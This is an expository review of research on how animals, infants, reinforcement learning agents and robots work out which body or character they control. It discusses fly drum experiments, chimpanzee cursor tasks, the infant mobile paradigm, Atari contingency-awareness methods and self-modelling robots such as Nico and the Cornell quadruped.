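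### Flies that try everything

A fly can search for what it controls when an experimenter changes the effects of its actions. Heisenberg, Wolf and Brembs, in *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila*, describe experiments on fruit flies attached to a meter that records how hard they try to turn. The fly beats its wings but can't go anywhere. A computer rotates a patterned drum around it, opposite to its attempted turns, so that the fly sees roughly what it would see if it were turning.

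The experimenters can also connect the drum to something else, such as the fly's thrust, the position of its abdomen or the posture of its legs. The fly does not know which of these moves the drum, so it goes through its repertoire of movements and compares them with the drum's rotation until it finds a correlation. It then holds the drum steady, whether pushing its abdomen to the left turns the drum clockwise or counterclockwise.

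The fly starts its search with a bias toward turning. When the experimenters switch control of the drum from thrust to turning, the fly regains control in less than a fifth of a second, but it needs several seconds when they switch from turning to thrust. Flies evolved in a world where a rotating view almost always means that they are turning, so they try turning first, much as the player assumes that she controls the little knight rather than one of the rocks.

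In a harder test, the experimenters surrounded the fly with a textured background and a single black stripe, which flies like to keep in front of them. When the fly tried to turn, the background moved as it normally would, but the stripe moved the opposite way. The harder a fly tried to bring the stripe to the front, the further back it went. Individual flies tried different solutions, but within 45 minutes every fly could hold the stripe in front. Heisenberg and colleagues point out that the flies had to change both the direction of their turns and how their efference copies worked.

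Heisenberg and colleagues also tested mutant flies that lack most of the brain's visual lobes and respond to the amount of visual motion but not its direction. These flies could steady the drum whether it was connected normally or in reverse. The researchers explain this with a simple rule: the fly continues a behaviour that brings it closer to the state it wants and abandons one that takes it further away.

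If that explanation is right, these flies are a counterexample to the order claim. The fly has its goal, a steady view, before it starts searching, and each movement it tries is an attempt to reach that goal. The dependence claim still holds, because only one kind of movement will steady the drum. The rule also works without an explicit marker for what the fly controls. But the fly has only one drum to control, so its task is like that of a player who can see only one character and has to learn which key moves it.

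Other experiments suggest that being in control helps flies learn. The experimenters heated a fly whenever it faced one of two patterns, and it learned to prefer the other. They then played back the same sequence of patterns and heat to a second fly, whose movements had no effect. According to Heisenberg and colleagues, the second fly learned considerably less. Brembs (2024), in *the speed or lack thereof of science*, reports that flies in this replay test showed no preference at all. Heisenberg and colleagues suggest that a fly without control may be distracted by searching for some behaviour that changes the temperature. If this speculation is right, searching for control interferes with learning when the fly has none.

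### Picking the right cursor

Chimpanzees and monkeys have played games much more like the one with four squares. The Royal Society's *Chimpanzees are self-starters* (2011) describes a Kyoto University study in which chimpanzees had to work out which of two cursors they could move, while the other replayed a recorded movement. Banguet and Hood's *I control therefore I am* (2011) reports that all three chimpanzees scored above 90%, where guessing would give 50%.

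A chimpanzee could have learned to recognise her cursor by the way it moved, without noticing that she was moving it. To test this, the researchers included a condition in which she controlled neither cursor. They also tried delaying the cursor's response to the trackball or rotating its direction of movement. Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who* reports that performance then fell below chance. A slight delay barely changes how a cursor looks, but it disrupts the match between the cursor's movement and the hand's, so this is good evidence that the chimpanzees relied on that match. They may also have been less tolerant than people, who can learn to steer a dot that moves at 90 degrees to the mouse.

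Kaneko and Tomonaga measured how long chimpanzees and humans took to detect their own cursor (*Relative Contributions of Kinematical Information and Goal Representation*). The distractor's goal affected the chimpanzees' times but not the humans'. People in the wolf game did confuse themselves with a rival that shared their goal, but they answered only after the chase, so detection times are more useful for testing whether agents identify the entity they control before pursuing a goal.

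Rhesus monkeys usually fail mirror self-recognition tests, but they can identify a cursor they control. Couchman (2012) trained monkeys and people to move a cursor with a joystick while a distractor partly matched their movements. The University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) reports four male monkeys and 40 undergraduates, though Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What’s Up* reports six monkeys. The distractor sometimes moved in exactly the opposite direction to the joystick and sometimes at random. After a few seconds, the monkey or student had to pick the controlled cursor from an array. The monkeys chose correctly more often than chance would predict, according to The Conversation's *Monkeys know their actions have effects*.

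In a later experiment, six macaques did best when the distractor cursor moved in the opposite direction to the joystick. An ideal observer would too, because a single movement is enough to rule out that distractor, while one that partly matches the joystick can take longer to rule out.

Couchman concludes that monkeys have "some understanding of self-agency". The results show that they can detect a contingency and use it to make a choice a moment later. "Understanding" implies more than this, because a short program could make the same choices. Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans*, add that macaques can learn by trial and error to sort events on a screen by whether their own response controlled them. This makes it less likely that the ability is limited to following a cursor, but it does not show how the monkeys represent the difference.

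In the cursor games, the animal's task was to pick the cursor it controlled. Success therefore doesn't show whether an animal with some other goal would identify its cursor first or start pursuing that goal immediately.

### Babies watching their own legs

Newborns tend to turn towards something that touches their cheek, a reflex called rooting. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes an experiment in which newborns rooted almost three times as often when the touch came from outside as when they touched themselves. A baby's own touch produces a sensation in the hand as well as the cheek, so the baby can tell it from an outside touch without searching among candidates.

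An image on a screen is harder to identify, because it's separate from the baby's body and might show anyone. The psychologist John Watson proposed that babies could use the strength of the contingency, meaning how closely what they perceive depends on what they do. When a baby moves an arm, what she sees perfectly matches what she feels. When she smiles at her mother, her mother often responds, but the form and timing of the response vary. The baby could therefore take a perfect match as a sign of her own body and an imperfect one as a sign of another person.

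Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested whether babies notice when a video exactly matches their own movements. For four minutes, 20 five-month-olds sat in front of two screens, one showing a live video of the baby's own legs and the other a recording of another baby's legs. All the babies wore yellow booties. Each baby's live video became the recording for the next baby, so on average the legs on the two screens moved about equally. The babies spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, and 16 of the 20 looked at them longer than at their own.

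They might have done this by glancing down and comparing their real legs with the two screens. Bahrick and Watson therefore tested 20 more babies with a large bib that hid their legs. These babies looked at the other baby 66% of the time, which suggests that they compared the image with what they felt.

The babies might still have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs. In a third experiment, another 20 babies saw their own legs on both screens, live on one and recorded a few minutes earlier on the other. They looked at the recording 69% of the time. They may have been bored with the live view, which they had already watched while the experimenters made the recording. But they still had to tell the two videos apart, and they could do so only by noticing which one matched their movements.

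The results for 29 three-month-olds were less clear. On average, they looked at the other baby 47% of the time, which is close to chance, but only three babies divided their attention fairly evenly. Fourteen looked mostly at their own legs and 12 mostly at the other baby's. Bahrick and Watson suggest that babies of this age may be moving from an interest in themselves to an interest in others. They acknowledge that some babies might have preferred one side, which would produce the same split.

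The five-month-olds solved a self-identification problem with two candidates, but this doesn't show that they thought "those are my legs". Bahrick and Watson say their results can't distinguish a baby who perceives herself on the screen from one who just responds to the match between her movements and the image. The babies also had no goal to achieve by moving the legs on the screen. They detected which image they controlled and then mostly looked at the other one.

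### Looking for the moment of discovery

In the mobile task, which dates from the 1960s, an experimenter ties a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that the baby is rewarded for kicking by seeing the mobile move. Over a few minutes, many babies start kicking more. *Infant Exploratory Learning* found that babies could discover the connection without a demonstration, and that those who did seemed to explore by moving their feet vertically, the direction that moved the mobile.

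Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tried to find the moment when a baby discovers that it controls a mobile. They tracked the mobile and the feet of 16 babies aged three to four months through four phases. The mobile stayed still for two minutes, and then the experimenter moved it for two minutes, regardless of what the baby did. Next, the baby's foot controlled it for up to six minutes. Finally, the experimenter disconnected the foot, and the mobile stayed still again.

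Babies moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter moved the mobile, which suggests that they didn't kick more during control just because a moving mobile excited them. Their movement was still low in the first minute of control, when the connected foot travelled 6.4 metres, but it averaged 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute of control. Choosing the most active minute exaggerates this increase, since even a baby who kicked at random would have some minutes that were busier than the first. But the rate after disconnection was 10.3 metres a minute, so the babies do seem to have become more active.

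Sloan and colleagues then built an "aha" detector, which calculated how fast the foot was moving over a sliding one-minute window and found the point where this rate rose most sharply. Babies whose activity increased enough to meet the usual standard for having noticed the connection had their sharpest rise early, midway or late. The early group's activity increased the most, by an average of 281%, compared with 175% and 151% for the other two groups. One boy nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after his foot was connected. A girl who met the same standard was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

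The detector would also identify a moment of discovery for a restless baby who had discovered nothing, because any uneven curve has a steepest point. The size of the boy's increase makes a real change more plausible, but a few babies in each group isn't much evidence for three distinct types of learner.

While the babies controlled the mobile, they typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for about two. Suppose a baby can't tell whether she is turning the mobile or it turns all the time. Seeing it turn while she kicks doesn't help, because both explanations predict that. If it stops when she stops, however, she can rule out the idea that it always turns. Sloan and colleagues therefore argue that stillness provides crucial evidence and that babies are probing the connection. But the babies also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile, so they may have paused out of surprise.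 Such a pause could still give them useful evidence.

### Kicking without understanding

A baby could also learn to kick more without understanding that her foot moves the mobile. If a moving mobile is rewarding, simple reinforcement will make her repeat whatever she was doing just before it moved. Over time, she will kick more with the connected foot than with the other. In computer simulations, an artificial baby with no representation of cause and effect produces the same pattern.

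Defenders of a causal explanation cite what babies do after the mobile is disconnected. *Infants and Mobiles* (2026) says that some babies briefly move more once the mobile stops responding, which psychologists call an extinction burst. A simple reinforcement learner should gradually give up when the reward disappears, but a baby who expects her kick to work might try harder. Sloan and colleagues make a similar argument about their own experiment, but the babies in it kept moving at about their peak rate and didn't clearly exceed it. A reinforcement learner would also take time to unlearn a habit, so two minutes of continued kicking is weaker evidence than a burst.

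An extinction burst does not settle whether babies represent their kick as the cause of the mobile's movement. *Infants and Mobiles* presents a model that discovers the cause and the effect without either being specified in advance, and adds a mechanism that makes a learner act when its expectations fail. With this mechanism, the model produces an extinction burst, but so does a simple reinforcement model. The burst is therefore evidence only that babies expect the mobile to move.

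*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) reproduces babies' preference for moving the limb connected to the mobile by combining prediction of outcomes with exploration, random variation in movement and a preferred level of activity. *From Kicking to Causality* (2025) argues that an agent needs to infer causes, rather than just detect correlations, to develop a robust sense of its own effects. This argument is a good reason to build causal inference into a robot, but it can't show that babies use it. When several mechanisms produce the same kicking, researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

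In *From movement to action*, van Pelt and Hunnius (2020) used scalp electrodes to look for signs of surprise in babies aged 3 to 4.5 months when an expected effect didn't occur. According to Brain Products' short summary of the study, only some of the babies showed evidence of causal models. This fits the idea that the ability to form such models is just emerging at that age, and it means that a group average could hide two quite different kinds of learner.

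Scott Kelso, one of the psychologists behind the 2023 mobile study, told Cosmos that at some point a baby recognises its causal powers and moves from spontaneous to intentional behaviour. This is close to the claim that agents identify what they control before pursuing a goal, but the experiment can't test that order because the same burst of kicking is the sign of both discovery and intentional action. A test would require a separate sign of discovery, such as a brain response when a kick fails to move the mobile, and a way to tell whether it appears before the baby starts kicking on purpose.

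The baby boy's later behaviour also makes it less likely that the two phases were cleanly separated. About 75 seconds after his sudden increase, he paused briefly and then began making short, fast kicks in bouts that each reliably turned the mobile about twice. If the increase did mark the start of deliberate kicking, he was still learning what he controlled while he used it.

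## Reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning program can become very good at a game without identifying which character it controls, provided the character never changes. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) lists scores for two established programs, Rainbow and IQN, which learn from the screen how much reward to expect from each action. Neither has a component for finding its own character. In Freeway, Rainbow typically scored 34.0 and IQN 33.6, compared with 29.6 for a human player. In Pong, they scored 21.0 and 20.6, compared with 14.6 for a human player.

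Each program has to learn only once what it controls, and this knowledge is stored implicitly in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Freeway, for instance, training lowers the value of "up" for images with a car just above the chicken. The program has no obvious place to label the chicken as its own. According to *OCAtari* (2023), which extracts lists of objects from Atari games, most deep reinforcement learning relies only on pixels.

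If a designer gave the program control of one of the cars after training, it would keep choosing actions that suit the chicken. It would need more training to act sensibly, and that training could overwrite what it had learned about the chicken.

### When the character changes

If control changes from round to round, a program that receives only the current image has a more basic problem, because it can get stuck in a loop. In the open-row game, the goal is midway between the two candidates. Suppose the program always makes the same press for the same image and starts by pressing "right". If it controls the left candidate, it wins in three presses. If it controls the right one, that candidate moves a step away from the goal. The new image shows which candidate moved, so the program should now press "left". But that brings back the starting image, so it presses "right" again and repeats these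 two moves forever.

The program can escape only by taking a route that avoids the starting image, such as moving up a row before going left. At best, it needs five presses on average, compared with four for a player who remembers her first press. It can win only because the other candidate stays still, so the board shows which one has moved. In the game with four white squares, the distractors move after every press, so a single image gives almost no clue to which square responded.

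Many programs that play Atari games receive the last four images instead of one. Four images show three moves, which would usually be enough for a player to identify her square if she knew what the keys do and which ones she had pressed. But the images don't record key presses, so it is not surprising that De Freitas and colleagues found standard deep learning programs poor at locating their own character.

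A designer could try to fix this by choosing the controlled square again in each round and giving the program a memory and its past presses as input. The memory could be a recurrent network, which carries numbers from one step to the next. Changing the weights to favour square A would help in a quarter of the rounds and hurt in most of the others, while changing them to favour whichever square has followed the recent presses would help in every round. Training should therefore push the weights towards a procedure for finding the square, while the memory stores which square it is in the current round. The trained program could then find a new square within a few presses, without changing its weights.

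This works only if the program can't do well by guessing which character it controls. If it controlled a knight in 90% of the rounds, it could do well by always steering the knight, and would gain little by checking. Training might also settle on a poor strategy before it finds a good one. Lintunen and Machado's agent has no memory beyond the last few images, and they suggest adding it as an extension. Most methods for finding the controlled part of a game have dealt with characters that never change.

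### Rewinding the game

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, gave an exact definition of what an agent controls on the screen. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let oᵃ(x, y) be the colour of the pixel at (x, y) in the next image if the agent takes action a. The contingent regions are

C(h) = {(x, y) : oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵇ(x, y) for some actions a and b}

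An Atari emulator can save and restore a game, so a program can measure directly which pixels its actions affect. It saves the game, tries one action, records the next image, then restores the game and tries another. Any pixel whose colour depends on the action is contingent. In Freeway, these pixels surround the chicken. In a shooting game, they can also include missiles, so the contingent regions may be separate.

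In the four-square game, a program that can rewind could try "up" and "left" from the same saved moment. If it also restored the random-number generator, every distractor would make the same move both times and only the controlled square would move differently. One comparison would identify the controlled square, whereas a player who can't rewind often needs more than one press because a distractor may move in the chosen direction by coincidence.

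Bellemare and colleagues trained a predictor to recognise contingent regions from the colours around each pixel in the current and previous images, so that finding them during play wouldn't require rewinding the game. They built the training set from game situations near those in a human player's game, with stretches of random actions added. Across 51 games, the predictor classified 96.9% of pixels correctly on average, but high accuracy is easier to reach because most of the screen usually doesn't respond to the player. Only 39.6% of the pixels it marked as contingent really were, and it found 57.3% of all contingent pixels. Bellemare and colleagues attribute these errors to their use of five-by-five pixel blocks, which blur the edges, and report that the predictor still found the area around the character in every game that had one.

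They also tried to learn the regions without rewinding, by modelling how each action changes the pixels. Average accuracy fell to 91.9%, and they had to set a threshold for how large an effect should count as control. The best threshold was 0.1 in Space Invaders and 10 in Beam Rider, so no single value suited every game.

A separate calculation then turned the predictor's output into one location. It began each game by treating every position on the screen as possible, then updated its estimate on the assumption that characters move smoothly. The learning program used the location to keep separate estimates for each part of the screen the character could be in, so a car in a given place could matter when the chicken was nearby but not when it was far away. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on 46 games they hadn't used during development and concluded that contingency awareness is generally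 useful for programs of this type. Because they trained the predictor before play began, the program learned to recognise its character first by design, and the tests don't show whether that order was necessary.

### The attentive dynamics model

Choi and colleagues removed the need for rewinding and human games. Their inverse model, called the attentive dynamics model, divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. For each of the 81 regions, one small network uses the region's appearance and how it has changed to produce a score e(i, j) for every possible action. Another network uses only its current appearance to produce an attention weight α(i, j). The weights add up to 1, and the model combines the scores as follows:

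p(action) = softmax(Σ α(i, j) × e(i, j))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Training reduces the loss −log p(a), where a is the action the agent took. The model is given no labels for the character's location, but it can predict the action well only by attending to a region that reveals it.

For example, suppose there are only two regions, one with the chicken and one with a car, and the agent has just pressed "up", one of three actions. The chicken's region gives "up" a score of 3 and the other actions 0. The car's region gives all three actions 0. If all the attention is on the chicken, the model gives "up" a probability of 91%, and its loss is 0.10. If the attention is evenly divided, the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If it is all on the car, the probability is 33% and the loss is 1.10. Because training reduces the loss, it moves attention to the chicken.

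This can go wrong when the agent keeps pressing the same key. Early in Freeway, it mostly presses "up", so the model can guess "up" correctly wherever it looks. Choi and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

L = L_action + Σ L_cell + λ × L_ent

L_cell trains each region to guess the action by itself, which helps when attention is in the wrong place. L_ent, the negative entropy of the attention weights, discourages the model from concentrating on one region without good reason, for instance when the character is in mid-jump and no region reveals the action. The extra terms helped the model find the chicken sooner in Freeway but made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge.

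The region with the most attention gives the character's estimated position. Choi and colleagues compared this estimate with the true position from the game's memory in four games, and it was typically one or two grid cells off. The error grew when the character entered a new room and shrank as the model learned what the room looked like.

### Rewarding new places

Choi and colleagues used the position to make the agent explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before it scores anything, and a program that acts more or less at random almost never gets that far. They therefore gave it a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely been in:

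r⁺ = 1 ÷ √n(x, y, c, R)

Here n is the number of times the agent has been at position (x, y) in room c with a score of R. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Because n depends on the score, old places count as new after the character picks up the key, when it needs to go back to a door.

The table compares four versions of the agent after 100 million steps of training. The first uses A2C, a standard learning algorithm. The second adds a bonus based on the room and score but not the position. The third adds the estimated position to the bonus, and the fourth uses the true position and room from the game's memory.

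| Game | No bonus | Bonus without position | Estimated position | True position and room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Frostbite | 1,099 | 941 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| Hero | 34,352 | 34,046 | 36,827 | 36,765 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 9 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,458 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Qbert | 19,620 | 21,587 | 23,962 | 24,422 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,056 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
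| Venture | 0 | 77 | 204 | 1,100 |

Including the estimated position in the bonus greatly improved results in Montezuma's Revenge. Replacing it with random coordinates gave about the same results as leaving it out, so the benefit didn't come from just having more situations to count. In Freeway and Private Eye, the bonus worked equally well without the estimated position. In Seaquest, position helped only when combined with the score. Without the score, the agent got 1,978 points, fewer than with no bonus. Each figure averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

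With a different learning algorithm, PPO, and five times as much training, the agent scored 11,618 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 29 for PPO alone. In these tests, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the one it chose. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that another method, random network distillation, reached similar scores at about the same time. That method rewards unfamiliar images and doesn't locate the character, so an agent can also explore well without finding its character.

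The position also went only into the count, and the network that chose the actions still received only images. Knowing the position helped the agent discover good behaviour during training, because the bonus changed which experiences it learned from. Once training was over, a designer could have deleted the attentive dynamics model without changing how the agent played.

The model would have difficulty identifying which of the four white squares it controls. It finds a character by learning what that character looks like, and it calculates attention from the current image alone. Four identical squares on a plain background would therefore get equal attention, however closely one of them followed the keys. A designer could have the model track each square and count how often that square's movements matched the agent's key presses, but this would require memory, which the original model lacks.

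### Features the agent can change separately

Other researchers tried to build control into the way a program describes the world. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) proposed learning a set of features, each paired with a policy that changes that feature and leaves the others alone. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) develops the idea. Its program has an encoder f, which compresses an image s into a few numbers, and a decoder g, which tries to rebuild the image from them. Each number fₖ has its own policy πₖ. The selectivity of feature k measures how much of the total change after an action belongs to that feature:

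sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| ÷ Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here s′ is the next image and E is the average over the images that might follow. If only feature k changes, its selectivity is 1. If two features change equally, each has a selectivity of 1/2. Training then minimizes

E[ ½ ‖s − g(f(s))‖² ] − λ Σₖ E[ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) × sel(s, a, k) ]

The first term of the objective is the image reconstruction error, which makes the features describe what is in the image. The second term rewards features that a policy can change independently, and λ sets this term's weight.

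The four-square game shows why the exact measure matters. Suppose the features are the horizontal and vertical positions of all four squares, and the player presses "up". Each square moves one step, so the total change is 4. The vertical position of the player's square always changes, so its selectivity is 1/4. A distractor moves vertically half the time, so its vertical position has an average selectivity of 1/8, even though she has no influence over it. *Independently Controllable Factors* also describes a directed version of the measure, which keeps the sign of the change in the numerator. A distractor's upward and downward moves then cancel out, giving an average of 0, while the player's square still gets 1/4.

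In one experiment, the program saw a single square on a 12 × 12 grid and had four actions to move it. It learned separate features for the square's horizontal and vertical positions, whereas an ordinary encoder and decoder rebuilt the image without separating the two. The program still learned these features when half the actions failed or had random effects. In another experiment, it had eight actions for moving two handwritten digits and learned the positions of both. The program controlled everything that moved in both experiments, so neither tested whether it could ignore a distractor.

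The two digits also show that controllable features needn't belong to a single body. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) handles scenes with varying objects by replacing the fixed list of features with vectors that a network generates for each scene. It gives the example of a light that an agent can switch on and off. The light would count as controllable, just like the agent's own arm. To tell which one was its arm, the agent would need other information, such as the fact that it can move its arm wherever it is standing but must walk to the switch to control the light.

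### From locating the character to learning skills

These Atari methods are now mostly of historical interest, but later agents have reused the idea. Some have an explicit representation of themselves. In *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction*, Nachkov (2024) built a Pong program with three learned vectors, one for each paddle and one for the ball. The program adds information about the state of its own "body" to its paddle's vector, and can predict where that paddle will be after an imagined sequence of moves. This is the sort of marker that the representation claim describes, but the program never had to find out what it controlled, because Nachkov chose which object would be the self and used the game's memory to teach the program where that object was. Rainbow and IQN play Pong very well without such a marker.

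Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer, from October 2026, uses contingency to learn skills. It discovers "options", which are courses of action, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder, that it can choose as a single decision. To find them, it learns features of its experience that change slowly, such as which room it is in, since moving between rooms may take many steps. For each of five such features, it learns one option that increases the feature and one that decreases it.

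A clock or slow traffic also changes slowly, so an option could be credited with changes it didn't cause. Wayfarer therefore also trains its features with an inverse model, which predicts an action from the image before it and another image some steps later. In Freeway, the slowest feature followed the chicken's height on the screen when Wayfarer used the inverse model, but followed the two slowest cars when it didn't. Across ten difficult games, Wayfarer did better with the inverse model, although this comparison used only three runs per game.

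The full Wayfarer system typically scored 5,108 in Montezuma's Revenge, where Rainbow and IQN scored 0 and the human reference is 4,753. In Beam Rider, it scored 5,168, well below IQN's 18,866. Its average score in Montezuma's Revenge, 4,187, is close to the 4,100 that Choi and colleagues' A2C agent reached after the same number of frames. But their agent learned from 16 copies of the game at once and used settings chosen for each game, while Wayfarer used one copy and the same settings for every game.

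Contingency helps Wayfarer decide which skills to learn, but the network that chooses its actions and options receives its own screen input and can also use things Wayfarer doesn't control, such as a countdown. Good play depends on these things too. For example, a player guiding a chicken across a road needs to see the traffic as well as the chicken.

### Small networks and lasting records

It is hard to tell whether a network as complicated as an Atari agent holds a record of its own actions, so Ye used a very small network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. The network predicts a few wavy signals, and its action pushes one of them up or down. Ye measures "agency gain", the error of a predictor that isn't given the action minus the error of one that is, so the gain is positive when including the action improves the prediction.

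Ye trained a network to keep a readable record of whether it was currently acting. A control network got the same training, but its actions were random noise with similar statistics instead of coming from its own internal state. The record was 95.3% accurate in the first network and 91.9% in the control. After Ye removed the training signal and ran both for another 5,000 steps, accuracy was 94.9% in the first network but only 53.9% in the control, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only when it is causally useful for prediction.

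The difference is large, but that explanation is less certain. Ye froze the networks' weights during the 5,000 steps, so the control's record must have failed because of changes in its inputs or running state, not because it unlearned anything. Ye also notes that a current action remains visible in the signal it affects, so the first network may have been detecting its action anew instead of preserving a record of it. The figures come from a single run of each network.

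A harder test was whether the network kept a record of having acted in the last 50 steps. The network had learned to account for its own actions in its predictions, but a simple readout detected recent action only 12.3% of the time, even after training aimed at this. Ye then added an input that rises when the network acts and fades by 5% a step afterwards, and detection rose to 56.5%. The improvement isn't surprising, because the new input partly supplies the answer. But it suggests that a program for the four-square game should receive its past presses directly, since a program with memory won't necessarily retain them.

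In a related experiment, the extra input barely changed the predictive advantage of knowing the action (80.7% with the input, 81.1% without). A network can therefore make good use of its own actions without the additional record this input provides. This counts against the representation claim, at least for prediction, although these networks had no goal to pursue.

Ye also found that training worked best when the network first learned to predict the signals while acting at random, and then learned to choose its actions. When it learned both together, the results depended heavily on how quickly it learned to act. This order applies to training and does not mean that an agent must identify which entity it controls at the start of every task. Ye's approach failed to produce purposeful movement on a two-dimensional grid, which even the simplest version of the four-square game requires.

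Building on Ye's work, Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, tests an agent made of simulated spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. The agent can choose an action that is comfortable now but harms it later. It changes its long-term behaviour according to the product of three numbers, which represent whether an event belongs to it, whether its action caused the event, and whether the event matters. If any of them is zero, it learns nothing lasting. After Han erased its memory of individual events, the agent still made the safe choice 92% of the time, whereas a version without the signal for whether its action caused the event never did.

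In a simpler simulation without spiking neurons, Han compared two agents that detected their own effects about equally well, with scores of 0.825 and 0.828. After losing their memory of events, one always avoided the harm and the other never did. Han had switched off long-term learning in the agent that failed, so it had no other way to retain what it had learned. A third agent detected its own effects no better than chance, but it also avoided the harm every time while it still had its memory of events, so detecting control was unnecessary for choosing well in the short term. None of these agents had to identify its own body among several candidates, because the experiment specified the owner of each event.

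### Coming first or being useful

Choi and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of whether an agent benefits from knowing which character it controls before it starts pursuing a goal. One version had the character's true position from the first step of training, while the other had to learn to estimate it during play. If an early start were essential, the first version should have scored much higher. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 6,600 and the other scored 6,635. The two scored the same in Freeway and nearly the same in Hero. In Private Eye and Venture, the version with the true position scored much higher, but it also had the true room number and made no errors in locating the character, so timing may not be the reason.

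The final scores may not show faster early learning, and they reflect learning over millions of steps. Once the attentive dynamics model has learned what the character looks like, it can estimate the character's position from the first image of a new round, so the agent doesn't have to search for the character before or after pursuing a goal. The best explanation of these results is that the controlled character's position is a useful feature, especially for deciding where to explore. Wayfarer also fits this explanation, because it learns its features, its skills and how to score points at the same time.

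None of this is strong evidence about the dependence claim. Good play in Freeway depends on which character the agent controls, but that character is always the chicken and never a car. To test the claim, researchers would need to train agents with memory on games where the controlled character changes between rounds. They would tell some agents which character they control at the first button press, some at the fifth, and some never. If agents told at the fifth press did as well as those told at the first, knowing early would be unnecessary. If both groups did better than agents never told, knowing would still be useful.

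## Robots and simulated bodies

A robot that uses a camera to guide its arm has to identify which arm in the image is its own. It may also have to learn the shape of its body, for example after a part breaks off. In the 2000s, engineers built one robot that could pick out its own arm and another that inferred its own shape before trying to walk.

### Recognising an arm

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) describe how Nico, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old child, learned to recognise its own arm. About every five seconds, Nico swept its arm to a random position. A program tracked the objects in its camera image and, about nine times a second, compared three explanations for each object's movement. Under the "inanimate" model, an object occasionally appears to move for no reason. Under the "self" model, its movement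 depends on whether Nico's motors are running. The "other" model, for people and animals, works like the self model, except that the program can't observe what drives the movement and has to estimate it.

The likelihood of the self model is a product with one term for each observation:

L_self = P(M₁ | Φ₁) × P(M₂ | Φ₂) × … × P(Mₜ | Φₜ)

M is whether the object moved at that moment, and Φ is whether Nico's motors were running.

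The program started with every probability set to 0.5, so it had no information that running motors make an arm move. It then observed for four minutes, without a mirror, while students walked past in the hallway. Afterward, it estimated a 73% chance that Nico's arm would appear to move when the motors were running and an 11% chance when they weren't. For inanimate objects, the estimate was 2%. Without being told which object was the arm, the program gave more weight to observations of objects that were probably Nico, so it learned which object it controlled and how that object behaved at the same time.

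The program starts by giving any new object an 80% chance of being inanimate, a 10% chance of being Nico and a 10% chance of being somebody else. If the object moves while Nico's motors are running, that movement is 36.5 times as likely under the self model as under the inanimate model, so a single observation changes the odds from 8 to 1 in favour of "inanimate" to more than 4 to 1 in favour of "self". Ruling out another person takes longer, because a person might happen to move at the same moment. But people also move while Nico's motors are still, which is unlikely under the self model.

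Gold and Scassellati then stopped the learning and put Nico in front of a mirror. It classed the reflected arm as "self" after one complete movement. It watched Gold for two minutes while he sat, drank water and juggled, and classed him as "other". They repeated the procedure 20 times, and Nico was right every time.

Gold and Scassellati's earlier method, in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, used the delay between a command and the resulting motion, but it made more mistakes when a person moved at the same time as the robot. Scassellati calls the newer method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*. It registers whether something moves but not in which direction, so it couldn't play the four-square game. Gold and Scassellati point out that the same equations could work with joint angles and paths through space.

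Nico had nothing to do once it had found its arm, so it carried out only the first half of the two-phase picture.

### Working out a body before walking

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that discovered the shape of its body, rather than which body it controlled, and then pursued a goal. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together.

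The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in a similar way. Very different bodies could produce the same few measurements, so the program looked for a movement for which the 15 simulations predicted tilts that differed as much as possible. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the simulations. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate simulated body to search for a way of walking, which the real robot then tried.

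Choosing movements in this way rules out more possibilities, just as pressing "left" does when most distractors go up. The engineers ran this version and two versions that moved at random 30 times each. The robot found the right arrangement of parts in 13 runs when it chose its movements, compared with seven and eight when it moved at random. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but the average error in the model also fell, from about 9.7 centimetres to 7.3.

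The engineers then used the best model from the 30 runs to produce 30 gaits. The real robot moved forward fairly consistently with these gaits, but not with random movements. Next, the engineers removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its earlier model, the robot estimated the length of the damaged leg to within 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for the random versions. It then found a new gait that suited its damaged body.

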